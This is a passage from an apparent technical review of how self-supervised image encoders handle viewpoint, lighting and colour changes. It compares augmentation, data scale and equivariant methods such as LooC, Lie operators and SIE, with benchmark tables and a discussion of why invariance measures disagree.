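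The results for direction of light fit this explanation. The Spatial model did better than the Appearance model, even though the Appearance model was trained on changes in brightness and colour. In ALOI a spotlight moves around the object in near darkness, so each photograph hides different parts of it in shadow, much as different crops would. Cropping seems to prepare an encoder for a change in lighting direction, although Purushwalkam and Gupta had assumed that no augmentation does.

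This evidence has some weaknesses. Ericsson and colleagues trained each model once, so their significance tests cover variation between images but not between training runs. The two measures give different results for the weaker encoders. By Mahalanobis distance on the ALOI viewpoints, the supervised network (34.7) and the Appearance model (38.8) were less invariant than the untrained network (32.4), although the Default (20.3) and Spatial (15.9) models still did best. Neither measure compares different objects on these photographs, so an encoder could score well on viewpoint while confusing a cup with a bowl.

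The test also doesn't measure invariance across different instances of a category, because both images in every pair show the same object or scene. The results therefore can't show whether augmentation helps an encoder treat a wooden chair and an office chair alike.

### What each kind of invariance costs

Each specialised model did poorly on the other kind of invariance. On ALOT's changes in the colour of light, the Spatial model scored 0.78, barely above the untrained network, and the Appearance model did almost as badly on ALOT's viewpoints. The Default model and four other self-supervised encoders, including a ResNet-50 version of DINO, usually fell in between. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that an encoder can't have high invariance of both kinds at once, but their results show only that existing recipes don't achieve this.

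To find out which invariances later tasks need, they froze the encoders and trained linear models on the representations. Three of the tasks were recognition, scored by accuracy. The other three were locating facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, in the 300W and CelebA datasets, and estimating athletes' poses in Leeds Sports Pose. These were scored by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for. In the table, "fused" means that the linear model received the representations of the Default, Spatial and Appearance models joined end to end, and "3 × Default" means that it received the joined representations of three separately trained Default models.

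| Task | Untrained | Supervised | Default | Spatial | Appearance | 3 × Default | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Caltech101 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Flowers | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 300W | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| CelebA | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
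| Leeds Sports Pose | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On recognition, the Default model did best of the three self-supervised models, so the standard augmentations suit the task they are best known for. On 300W, the Appearance model came first with 0.68. The Default model reached 0.47 and the Spatial model 0.17, which is worse than the untrained network. Crops change a face's position in the frame, so an encoder that becomes invariant to them loses information about where the eyes are. The other two tasks support this pattern much less. On CelebA, where even the untrained network scored 0.47, the Appearance model led the Default model by only 0.02, and on Leeds Sports Pose the Default model did best.

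Ericsson and colleagues also used a more flexible, non-linear model to predict the properties of rendered scenes in the Causal3DIdent benchmark from the representations. For the object's rotation around its three axes, $R^2$ was between 0.62 and 0.67 with the Spatial model and between 0.79 and 0.84 with the Appearance model, so invariance training had reduced the information about pose without removing it. For the object's colour, $R^2$ was 0.93 with the Spatial model and 0.56 with the Appearance model. With all three representations joined, $R^2$ was 0.85 to 0.89 for rotation and 0.92 for colour.

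Fusion offers supporters of augmentation a way to avoid the trade-off, but it requires running three encoders. On 300W, the fused representation scored 0.65 and three Default models scored 0.52, so the gain came from the mix of invariances. On CelebA and Leeds Sports Pose, three Default models did almost as well as the mix, so most of the gain there came from having more encoders.

### The argument from scale

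Training on small artificial changes can also prepare a network for larger ones. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, trained classifiers on small labelled images centred in a padded frame, then moved the test images by up to eight pixels, a quarter of their width. Without augmentation, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% in the worst position. After training with flips and random shifts of at most four pixels, its accuracy was between 95.6% and 96.0% at every position. Networks without convolutions, however, needed some shifts in their training. Strong augmentations that left out shifts raised a vision transformer's accuracy on centred images from 77.6% to 95.1% but did little to make it more robust to shifts.

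Gunasekar suggested that with extremely large datasets, robustness might come from the amount of data rather than the network's design, but didn't test this. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) call the idea "robustness by large-scale" and also attribute it to the CLIP team.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images with a random square crop as the only augmentation. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lose accuracy when the same categories appear in another form, such as sketches. CLIP reduced this loss by up to 75%. The paper says that CLIP gets around the problem of poor generalisation by assuming that its training set is so large that every test image will resemble something in it, and calls this assumption naive.

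Captions could be responsible instead of scale, because they link different chairs through the word "chair". *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* (2022) provides evidence against that explanation. With the same training images, language supervision gave no more robustness than ordinary labels, and the variety of the images made the difference. But labels also link different chairs, so the comparison shows that variety matters among encoders trained with such links, but doesn't show whether variety can replace them.

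Other work on CLIP suggests that augmentation partly substitutes for data. According to *SLIP* (2021), CLIP needed less augmentation because it had 400 million image-text pairs, whereas with 15 million pairs, changes mainly to augmentation improved performance significantly. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024) found that augmentation generally helped but lowered zero-shot accuracy when the network trained on the data only once. That makes sense if augmentation helps mainly by keeping a network from seeing identical images repeatedly.

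Members of the DINOv2 team tested this idea without captions. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues retrained DINOv2 on three datasets of between one million and 140 million images. In one version, every crop of a photograph received the same colour change, but the change varied between photographs. This kept the artificial variety in the training set while removing the colour differences it had created between crops of the same photograph. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet stayed well above 80% for all three datasets, though slightly below that of the original training method.

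This version kept most of its tolerance of colour changes, as the average similarity between altered copies of a photograph fell only from 0.69 to 0.64. If encoders learned to ignore only the differences between their training pairs, it should have lost much of that tolerance. Moutakanni and colleagues concluded that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging the dataset and that the invariance it enforces is secondary.

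They then removed all colour changes and random resizing, leaving only crops and masked patches. Trained on the larger ImageNet-22k, this version reached 84.0% on ImageNet, even though earlier studies had reported losses of at least ten points from removing a single augmentation. But its small crops covered only about 15% of the photograph, so the crops in a pair still showed different parts of an object. The experiment undermines the case for colour augmentation but not for cropping, and it didn't test new viewpoints.

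In DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues make the broadest case for scale, arguing that training without labels can draw on almost unlimited images and yield one encoder for many tasks. They also stress that more images don't automatically help, so their argument is for varied, balanced data rather than size alone. In short training runs, a model trained on raw web images scored 63.3 at finding photographs of Paris landmarks, while one trained on their selected mixture scored 85.9.

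### What the view predicts

No training pair links the front of a chair to its back, so scale has to work indirectly. A large collection contains chairs at many intermediate angles, and neighbouring views share parts. Crops of an armrest from two photographs may look almost alike and get similar representations. Because the loss also pulls each crop's representation towards those of other crops from the same photograph, the representations of the two photographs can move closer even though they never form a pair. A chain of such links could connect the front to the back. The same process could connect the wooden chair to the office chair through designs that resemble both.

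If this view is right, the viewpoint gap should shrink as the photographs become more varied, even if each pair still comes from a single photograph. It should shrink first for objects that people photograph from all sides and last for rare angles, such as a chair seen from the floor. The instance gap should shrink faster where a collection contains many designs in similar poses. MoCo v2's results fit this, since the larger training set narrowed the instance gap more than the viewpoint gap, but two training runs are weak evidence of a trend.

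The view would lose support if the viewpoint gap stayed the same while datasets grew and accuracy on ordinary photographs rose, or if encoders trained on pairs of real views had a lasting advantage over encoders trained on crops of the same images. Failures on familiar objects in unusual poses are harder to interpret, because supporters can reply that the dataset contained too few such poses. These failures can test the view only if supporters say in advance how much data should be enough.

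That reply doesn't apply to small camera shifts, which random crops imitate in almost every training pair. Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, to find each test image's closest match among other images of the same category. The most damaging one-pixel shift still changed that match for roughly 40% of the images.

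## The view that viewpoint information should be kept, not discarded

The first two views treat it as a fault when a chair's representation changes as the chair turns, and disagree only about what it takes to remove the change. Supporters of the third view doubt that a general-purpose encoder should remove it. They argue that many tasks need the information that invariance discards, and that an encoder that has learned how objects turn may recognise new objects better than one trained to ignore turning. These arguments need separate evidence, because an encoder could be excellent at detecting which way a chair faces but no better at recognising it as a chair.

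### Tasks that need what invariance removes

Some tasks need information that an invariant encoder discards. Grasping an object requires knowing its orientation, as with the robot arm and the chair, and in pose estimation the orientation is the output. Fine-grained recognition, such as telling bird species apart, often relies on colours that the usual augmentations teach an encoder to ignore. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a display program that has to work out which way up a photograph goes. Locating facial landmarks is another such task, and Ericsson and colleagues' crop-trained encoder did worse at it than an untrained one.

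Whoever trains a general encoder has to choose its invariances before knowing the tasks. Keeping viewpoint information is safer in one respect, because a classifier can give zero weight to the numbers that encode pose, but no later program can recover information that the encoder has dropped. However, the classifier then has to learn from labelled examples which numbers to ignore. If all the chairs in those examples face the camera, the classifier may come to depend on pose and fail on a chair that faces away.

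Ibrahim, Bouchacourt and Morcos (2022), in *Robust Self-Supervised Learning with Lie Groups*, point out that a program can easily rotate a whole picture but not a single object within it, and that the tolerance gained from augmentation often doesn't carry over to new objects. An equivariant encoder might avoid this second problem, because one rule $M_t$ would describe a given turn for every object, so what the encoder learned about turning from one set of chairs would apply to another.

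*Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026) shows how this can work on handwritten digits. The encoder turns each picture into 70 numbers, and a matrix called an operator acts on those numbers to represent a 36-degree rotation. The training digits are rotated at most 72 degrees from upright. Before classifying a digit, the program applies the operator in reverse as many times as needed to return the representation to its upright form. It doesn't know the angle of a test digit, so it tries all ten rotations and keeps the one whose result best matches stored upright examples.

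With the operator, the network's accuracy stayed nearly constant around the full circle, because repeating a 36-degree step reaches angles that no training image showed. The same network lost accuracy sharply beyond 72 degrees when the operator was removed. Dinh and Deny acknowledge that nobody has yet shown such methods to work on large, complex datasets outside the range of training. Digits are also an easy case, because rotating a flat picture only rearranges what is already visible, whereas turning a chair brings new surfaces into view.

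### LooC: a separate space for each augmentation

Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC), by Xiao and colleagues, adds several projection heads to the MoCo v2 encoder. One head is trained to be invariant to every augmentation, as usual, and each of the others to all augmentations but one. In the experiments, colour changes, texture changes and rotations of the whole picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees had their own heads, while crops, flips and blur did not.

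Suppose the method uses only rotation and colour. The program makes four copies of one photograph of a chair. The first, the query, has a quarter-turn and a red tint. The second gets its own random turn and tint, the third shares only the query's turn, and the fourth shares only its tint. In the fully invariant space, the query has to match the second copy. In the rotation space, it has to match the third, and the second and fourth count as negatives along with other photographs. Only rotation reliably distinguishes the third copy from those two, so the head for this space needs information about rotation, which the encoder has to supply.

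In the space that keeps augmentation $i$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_{i,i}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=0}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{i,j}/\tau) + \sum_{k^-} \exp(q_i \cdot k^-/\tau)}$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $k_{i,j}$ the $j$-th other copy of the same photograph, $k_{i,i}$ the copy that shares the query's setting for augmentation $i$, and $k^-$ runs over other photographs. Training averages this over all the spaces. Later tasks can use the encoder's own representation, or the joined outputs of all the heads, a version that Xiao and colleagues call LooC++.

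A ResNet-50 was trained on about 125,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, and linear probes were then used to predict a picture's category and which of four rotations it had undergone.

| Encoder | Rotation (%) | Category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo v2 | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo v2, copies rotated independently | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo v2, both copies rotated alike | 45.5 | 78.1 |
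| LooC with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Adding rotation to MoCo's augmentations lowered its score on identifying rotations by 18 points, whereas LooC, trained with the same rotations, gained four. The encoder for which both copies of each photograph always had the same rotation lost almost as much as MoCo. This is a problem for the view that encoders ignore only what differs within a pair. On that view, the encoder should have kept information about rotation, which could help it tell photographs apart. The result fits Moutakanni and colleagues' experiment, in which DINOv2 stayed tolerant of colour changes even when all crops of a photograph had the same change.

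LooC's gains were largest on fine-grained recognition. On iNaturalist, which covers 1,010 species, MoCo v2 scored 36.2% and LooC++ with colour and rotation heads scored 46.1%. But when Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo v2 the same three augmentations as LooC++ and a comparable set of extra heads, it reached 43.4%, against 45.9% for LooC++. The separate spaces therefore account for about a quarter of the improvement over plain MoCo v2.

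LooC also did better on ObjectNet, a test set of objects photographed from unusual viewpoints. With a rotation head it reached 34.2% on 13 categories, against 29.2% for MoCo v2. ObjectNet is the closest LooC comes to a test of real viewpoint changes, since its own rotations only turn the picture in its plane. However, Xiao and colleagues give no ObjectNet score for MoCo v2 trained with rotations, so the gain may come from the augmentation rather than the separate space. The same encoder did worse on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, with 42.7% against 48.2%.

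### The Lie operator: learning the turn itself

Ibrahim and colleagues use pairs of frames that show one object in two poses, as a video would. They learn a transformation that maps one frame's representation to the other's, instead of pulling the two representations together.

Their method takes its name from Lie groups, families of transformations that vary continuously, such as all rotations about an axis. It is awkward to learn rotation matrices directly by small numerical adjustments, because the sum of two rotation matrices isn't a rotation matrix. The method therefore learns a generator, a matrix $L$ that describes an infinitesimally small turn, and obtains larger turns from the matrix exponential

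$$\exp(tL) = I + tL + \tfrac{1}{2}(tL)^2 + \cdots$$

For instance, if $L = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, then $\exp(tL)$ rotates the plane by angle $t$. Rotating by $0$ changes nothing, and rotating by $s$ and then by $t$ is the same as rotating by $s + t$.

In one training step:

1. The encoder turns the two frames into representations $z$ and $z'$.
2. A small network takes $z$, $z'$ and the distance $\delta$ between the frames, and outputs coordinates $t = (t_1, \dots, t_d)$.
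3. The program computes the operator $\hat{g} = \exp(t_1 L_1 + \cdots + t_d L_d)$ from $d$ learned generators.
4. It multiplies $z$ by $\hat{g}$, which gives a prediction $\hat{z}$ of the second representation.

The encoder, the small network and the generators all learn together, by reducing the loss

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{ssl}}\left[\ell_{\mathrm{ssl}}(z) + \ell_{\mathrm{ssl}}(z')\right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{Lie}}\,\ell_{\mathrm{Lie}}(\hat{z}, z') + \lambda_{\mathrm{euc}}\|z' - \hat{z}\|^2 + s(\delta)\|t\|^2$$

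The first term is the self-supervised loss of whichever method the operator extends, applied to each frame separately. The Lie term is a contrastive loss that is lower when the prediction is closer to the true second frame than the negatives are. The squared distance pulls the prediction towards the true second frame and stabilises training. The last term uses $s(\delta) = 1/(1 + e^{|\delta|})$ to keep $t$ small when the frames are close together, since a small turn should need only small coordinates.

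The negatives in the Lie term include other objects and $z$, the representation of the untransformed frame. Without $z$ among them, the encoder could map every view of an object to the same point and the operator could do nothing, which would make the prediction perfect and the encoder invariant. When $z$ is a negative and coincides with the target $z'$, it matches the target at least as well as the prediction does, so the fraction inside the logarithm can't exceed one half and the loss can't fall below $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

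To test the method, Ibrahim and colleagues rendered nearly 500,000 images of 3D models from 52 categories, with 50 objects in each. The objects turn in steps of four degrees, either in the image plane or in depth. For turns in depth, all three angles are always equal, so these poses follow a single path and cover only a small part of the possible orientations.

They first tried seven existing networks, including CLIP, SimCLR, a masked autoencoder (MAE) and VICReg. VICReg matches pairs without negatives and avoids collapse by keeping the numbers in the representation varied and uncorrelated. After a linear probe or fine-tuning, every network did well on familiar objects in typical poses, but accuracy was 30% to 70% lower for new poses and new objects. Part of each gap is the usual difference in accuracy between training and test data, since the familiar objects came from the training set,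 but gaps this large still show a serious weakness.

They then gave encoders already trained on ImageNet further self-supervised training, with and without the operator, in which half of the objects turned. For SimCLR they added a control, SimCLR Frames, which received the same pairs of frames but only had to match them. The table gives accuracy in percent for classifiers that also trained with half of the objects in varied poses.

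| Encoder | Evaluation | Familiar objects, new poses | New objects, new poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | fine-tuned | 53.0 | 30.7 |
| MAE + Lie | fine-tuned | 66.7 | 41.0 |
| VICReg | linear probe | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| VICReg + Lie | linear probe | 80.5 | 62.0 |
| SimCLR | linear probe | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| SimCLR Frames | linear probe | 65.2 | 58.0 |
| SimCLR + Lie | linear probe | 70.0 | 59.0 |
| SimCLR | fine-tuned | 70.2 | 61.1 |
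| SimCLR Frames | fine-tuned | 70.7 | 61.8 |
| SimCLR + Lie | fine-tuned | 70.9 | 61.8 |

In linear probes, the operator clearly helped with familiar objects in new poses. Matching rotated frames alone did not help SimCLR, so the gain doesn't come just from the extra pairs. On new objects, however, the operator added only about one point to VICReg and SimCLR, and only 0.2 points to VICReg when those objects were in typical poses. The operator helped more when few of the classifier's training objects varied in pose. When 5% did, VICReg gained 14.4 points on familiar objects and 3.7 on new ones. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of SimCLR's advantage over the control.

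Only MAE gained much on new objects, and the gain may not come from learning how objects rotate. Plain MAE never compares one image with another, so any contrastive loss might have improved it, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train an MAE version of the frame-matching control. Removing the squared-distance term while keeping the Lie term lowered accuracy on new objects by 10.5 points, slightly more than the whole gain. MAE also started from a very low level. With the operator and fine-tuning, it reached 41.0%, almost 20 points below a linear probe on plain VICReg.

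The results on ordinary photographs are also consistent with a general improvement. After short fine-tuning on ImageNet, the operator raised MAE's accuracy from 63.6% to 67.6% on upright photographs and from 34.5% to 37.1% on randomly rotated ones. If the benefit came mainly from handling rotation, accuracy should have risen more on the rotated photographs.

The operator also isn't used when the finished system classifies an image. The classifier receives only one image, so there is no second frame from which to infer $t$, and the system doesn't turn the object back to a standard pose as Dinh and Deny's does. Any benefit must come from what the encoder and classifier learned during training.

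### Equivariance in an intermediate layer

LooC and the Lie operator both place heavy demands on the final representation, where the pressure for invariance is strongest. In *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) move the equivariance term to an earlier layer and leave the loss on the final output unchanged. They call the method "soft" because it encourages equivariance without guaranteeing it.

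The encoders are small vision transformers with 12 layers. After the third layer, the network still has a separate representation for each patch, arranged in a grid. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, these representations should move to new places in the grid but otherwise stay the same. Rearranging the grid therefore gives the expected result of a turn without a learned predictor. A contrastive loss compares the rearranged grid, patch by patch, with the one the network produces from the turned picture, using patches from other photographs as negatives.

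Cropping doesn't fit this scheme, because no inverse operation can restore the pixels it removes. Part of each batch therefore gets quarter-turns, flips and changes of scale instead of crops, while the rest keeps the usual augmentations. The class token enters the network only after the third layer, to keep the grid purely spatial.

The method raised the ImageNet accuracy of MoCo v3, a version of MoCo for vision transformers, from 68.4% to 69.3%. Without the equivariance term but with all the other changes, accuracy was 68.8%, so the term accounted for slightly more than half of the gain. DINO gained 0.3 points. The gains were somewhat larger on other tests: 1.1 points on corrupted photographs, 1.2 on photographs with small perturbations such as shifts and rotations, and 1.7 points of average precision in object detection with a frozen encoder. Training needed only 0.8% more computation.

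The drawback depends on where the term is applied. A higher rotation score in the table means the final representation is more equivariant.

| Equivariance term | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Rotation score |
|---|---|---|
| None (MoCo v3) | 68.44 | 0.804 |
| Layer 3 | 69.28 | 0.840 |
| Layer 9 | 68.72 | 0.888 |
| Layer 12 | 68.18 | 0.924 |

Applying the term to the last layer made the output most equivariant but pushed accuracy slightly below that of plain MoCo v3. The same pattern held for two earlier methods. AugSelf, which trains an encoder to predict how the augmentations of two copies differ, scored 67.6% with this extra task on the last layer and 68.2% with it on the third, but neither score improved on MoCo v3 alone.

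These experiments cover only rotations, flips and scalings of flat images. The method requires a rule for where each patch should go, and no such rule exists for a chair seen from a new side. Lee and colleagues did test classification on renderings of 3D objects, where accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.2%. But they report the control without the equivariance term only for ImageNet, so the added 90-degree rotations may explain part of this gain.

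### Where large encoders keep orientation

Some encoders seem to keep orientation information in their middle layers without being trained to. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, adapted a classic psychological test in which people see two pictures of an unfamiliar block figure and decide whether one is a rotated view of the other or of its mirror image. They averaged the patch representations for each picture from every layer of CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a supervised vision transformer, then trained a small network to make the same decision. Each task had 20,000 pairs, half of them mirrored.

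For fruit on a table and for block figures seen from the same height, the early and middle layers of most encoders contained enough information. CLIP and DINOv2 lost it towards the final layers, while DINOv3 kept it. For rotated strings of letters, CLIP and DINOv3 kept the information to the end, but DINOv2 had it only in earlier layers. When the camera could move freely around the block figures, only the largest DINOv3 model tested succeeded, and only around layers 18 and 19. A masked autoencoder failed at every layer, and the supervised networks generally did worse than the others.

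The study has an important limit as evidence about pose, because an encoder could ignore an object's orientation completely and still solve the task if it represented the object's three-dimensional shape and distinguished left-handed from right-handed versions. The later layers may also fail for a reason unrelated to pose. The test requires an encoder to tell mirrored objects apart, but DINOv2's training includes horizontal flips, which reward an encoder for treating a picture and its mirror image alike. However, CLIP's final layers also lost the information about objects, and its training includes few augmentations other than crops.

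For more direct evidence, Mason and colleagues rotated one block figure through a full circle and plotted its representations in two dimensions. In layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the points formed a smooth ring in the order of the angles, while in layer 3 they showed no such structure. The middle layers therefore represent the angle, at least for a simple object and one kind of rotation. A later program that needs pose may be able to read it from these layers without an equivariant encoder. The class token, which many applications use, did considerably worse than the averaged patches.

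### Pose prediction and recognition on 3DIEBench

Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, introduced 3DIEBench, a benchmark that measures pose prediction and recognition on the same images. It contains about 2.5 million renderings of 52,472 objects in 55 categories, with each object shown in 50 random poses. A linear probe predicts the category from one image, and a small network predicts the rotation between two images of the same object. All 50 views of an object seem to be in the same set, either training or validation, because Garrido and colleagues put the chance of randomly picking the right view of a validation object at 2%, or 1 in 50. The benchmark therefore tests recognition of objects that the encoder has not seen.

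SIE splits a representation of 512 numbers in half. One half is trained to stay the same when the object turns. For the other half, a second network is trained to turn the rotation into a matrix that maps the first view's representation to the second's. Earlier equivariant methods gave their predictors the rotation as an extra input, but the predictors learned not to use it, so the encoders became as invariant as ordinary ones. SIE prevents this by computing the matrix from the rotation alone.

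*EquiCaps* (Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues, 2025) later compared these methods again and added a version of the benchmark in which objects also shift position. The EquiCaps method uses capsules, which are groups of units that represent whether something is present and in what pose. Rotation is scored by $R^2$, and the supervised row gives results for networks trained separately for each task.

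| Encoder | Category (%) | Rotation ($R^2$) | Category with shifts (%) | Rotation with shifts ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 86.5 | 0.77 | 80.1 | 0.73 |
| SimCLR | 86.7 | 0.52 | 80.1 | 0.44 |
| SimCLR + AugSelf | 87.4 | 0.75 | 80.9 | 0.69 |
| EquiMod | 87.4 | 0.50 | 80.8 | 0.43 |
| VICReg | 84.3 | 0.45 | 74.7 | 0.39 |
| SIE | 82.9 | 0.73 | 75.6 | 0.45 |
| EquiCaps | 83.2 | 0.78 | 76.9 | 0.73 |

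Training an encoder to keep pose information improves pose prediction. SIE, which builds on VICReg, raised $R^2$ from 0.45 to 0.73, but almost all of this gain disappeared when the objects also shifted. EquiCaps did about as well as the supervised network with and without these shifts.

Methods designed to keep viewpoint information hardly improved recognition. SIE and EquiCaps were less accurate than SimCLR on both versions of the benchmark, and less accurate than VICReg on the original one. AugSelf gained 0.7 points over SimCLR, but so did EquiMod, whose predictor ignores the rotation and whose pose prediction was no better than SimCLR's. In Garrido and colleagues' experiments, AugSelf scored 85.1% on categories, 1.6 points below SimCLR, with the same $R^2$ of 0.75. Such a small and inconsistent difference is weak evidence that encoding rotation improves recognition.

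Changing the training pairs affected accuracy far more than keeping pose information did for any method. The encoders in the table trained on pairs of pictures that showed an object in two poses. When Garrido and colleagues gave both pictures the same pose and relied on ordinary augmentations, SimCLR's accuracy at categorising new objects fell by about 16 points, from 86.7% to 71.2%, and VICReg's by about 12, from 84.7% to 72.8%. This favours the view that the training pairs matter most. It contrasts with Ibrahim and colleagues' result for SimCLR Frames, perhaps because the encoders in that study had already trained on ImageNet and then saw only about 2,600 objects, half of them turning.

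Training on pairs with different poses also removed less pose information than the third view assumes. SimCLR's $R^2$ for predicting rotation was 0.54 when its pairs shared a pose and 0.50 when they didn't, while VICReg's fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Garrido and colleagues attribute the remaining pose information to the projection head, which learns much of the invariance, as in SimCLR's rotation test.

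The evidence supports keeping viewpoint information for tasks that involve predicting viewpoint. For recognising new objects, the digit experiment shows that explicitly modelling rotation can help in principle, but on 3D objects the benefit is at most a few points, except for MAE, where the larger gain has other possible explanations.

The methods with the best pose scores also need information that ordinary photographs lack. Training SIE requires the exact rotation between two pictures, which is easy to record for renderings but hard to obtain for photographs. Following several properties at once can also be difficult. Garrido and colleagues report only slight losses in rotation prediction when SIE also has to follow colour, but *Equivariant Representation Learning for Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Learning via Image Reconstruction* (2024) reports that $R^2$ falls from 0.72 to 0.50,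 about the level of plain SimCLR. *In-Context Symmetries* (2024) tries to avoid a fixed choice between ignoring and following rotation by letting the context supplied to the network determine which it does.

*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known rotations. Two frames of a video differ in ways that can't be predicted from the first frame, such as whether a car turns left or right, and an encoder trained to match the frames tends to discard this unpredictable information. The method infers a hidden variable from both frames to account for the difference, and penalises the variable for carrying too much information, since it could otherwise copy the second frame. On videos, the resulting encoder kept information about how objects accelerate, which the comparison methods had lost, and classified the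 objects about as accurately as before.

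## Why different measures of invariance disagree

A supervised network is more invariant to viewpoint than MoCo v2 when measured by the RIS, but less invariant when measured by average cosine similarity. Both comparisons use ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and images from ALOI, the turntable collection. The table shows the scores that Purushwalkam and Gupta reported in 2020 (for the ten best units) beside those that Ericsson and colleagues reported in 2021.

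| What changes | RIS, supervised | RIS, MoCo v2 | Similarity, supervised | Similarity, MoCo v2 | Similarity, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Direction of light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Colour of light | 99.9 | 99.7 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The order reverses between the RIS and average similarity in every row, though the margins in the last row are too small to mean much. If the RIS is the better guide, training on altered copies of single photographs leaves a viewpoint gap. By average similarity, however, MoCo v2 has no such gap on these photographs, and the model trained only on crops and flips scores even higher, at 0.88.

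### What each score rewards

A high RIS requires a few units that keep responding to an object as it turns and don't respond to anything else.

Average similarity uses all 2,048 numbers but compares only views of the same object. So an encoder gets the maximum score if an object's representation never changes, even if every other object has the same representation.

The scores also differ in how they treat individual units. Multiplying every representation by the same rotation matrix preserves the angles and distances between them, so cosine similarity would stay the same. But the RIS could fall because each unit would now be a mixture of the old ones, even though the encoder would be no less invariant.

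The supervised network's lead on the RIS grows when the score uses 25 units instead of ten. This suggests that the lead doesn't come from just a few exceptionally stable units, which the RIS selects and an average over the whole representation dilutes. If it did, it should shrink as the score includes more units. The order could still reverse if the score included more than 25 units, which are only 1.2% of the representation, but the published scores show no sign of this.

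A likelier explanation is that MoCo v2 represents different ALOI objects as more alike than the supervised network does. Its representations of one object's views could then be closer together than the supervised network's, yet easier to confuse with those of another object. This is an inference, since neither paper reports how similar the representations of different ALOI objects are.

### Two imaginary encoders

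Suppose encoder A gives an average similarity of 0.95 between two views of the same object and 0.93 between views of different objects, while encoder B gives 0.80 and 0.20. A appears more invariant if we compare only the average similarity between views of the same object, but in A, two views of a chair are typically barely more similar than a chair and a table.

Suppose we use each encoder to find a second view of the chair among photographs of other objects. If every similarity equalled its average, both searches would always succeed, even with A, whose averages are 0.95 and 0.93. But similarities vary, so assume they are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for A and 0.10 for B. With A, each photograph of another object then has a 24% chance of ranking above the second view of the chair, so about 24 out of 100 would. With B, the chance is about 1 in 90,000, even though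 its similarities vary five times as much.

Several simple corrections also put B ahead:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between views of one object | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The same, minus similarity between objects | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Similarity after subtracting the average representation | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Distance between views ÷ distance between objects (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.50 |

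The third row assumes many objects and representations of equal length. If $w$ is the similarity within an object and $b$ the similarity between objects, subtracting the average turns $w$ into $(w-b)/(1-b)$. In the last row, a similarity $s$ corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2-2s}$.

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, build a correction like the last one into their measure:

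$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{M} \cdot \frac{1}{|D||G|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{g \in G} m\big(f(gx), \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of test images, $G$ a set of transformations and $\hat{f}(x)$ the average representation of all transformed versions of $x$. The function $m$ is a distance, and $M$ is the average distance between different images. Lower values mean more invariance.

Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks whose layers are designed to be equivariant to rotations in 45-degree steps, training ten of each on rotated handwritten digits. The equivariant networks were more invariant by cosine similarity without the division by $M$, but the ordinary networks were more invariant with it. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the equivariant networks keep rotated versions of a digit closer together, while the ordinary ones may push different digits further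 apart. The conflicting ALOI results could have the same cause.

The choice of distance also affects the result. When Kvinge and colleagues used Euclidean distance instead, the special networks were more invariant even after the division. They also compared four ImageNet encoders on photographs and their mirror images. SimCLR was the most invariant by both distances, but DINO was more invariant than the two supervised networks by only one.

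### Other possible causes of the conflict

Before computing similarity, Ericsson and colleagues subtracted an average representation, as in the third row of the example, and rescaled by the covariance. The paper doesn't say which photographs they averaged. If they used the ALOI photographs, different objects would have an average similarity of about zero in every encoder. MoCo v2's lead then couldn't come from a general closeness of all objects, although particular objects, such as two cups, might still have similar representations. If they used ImageNet, the ALOI photographs might all differ from the average in the same way, because they share a studio setting, and so have high similarity even when they show different objects.

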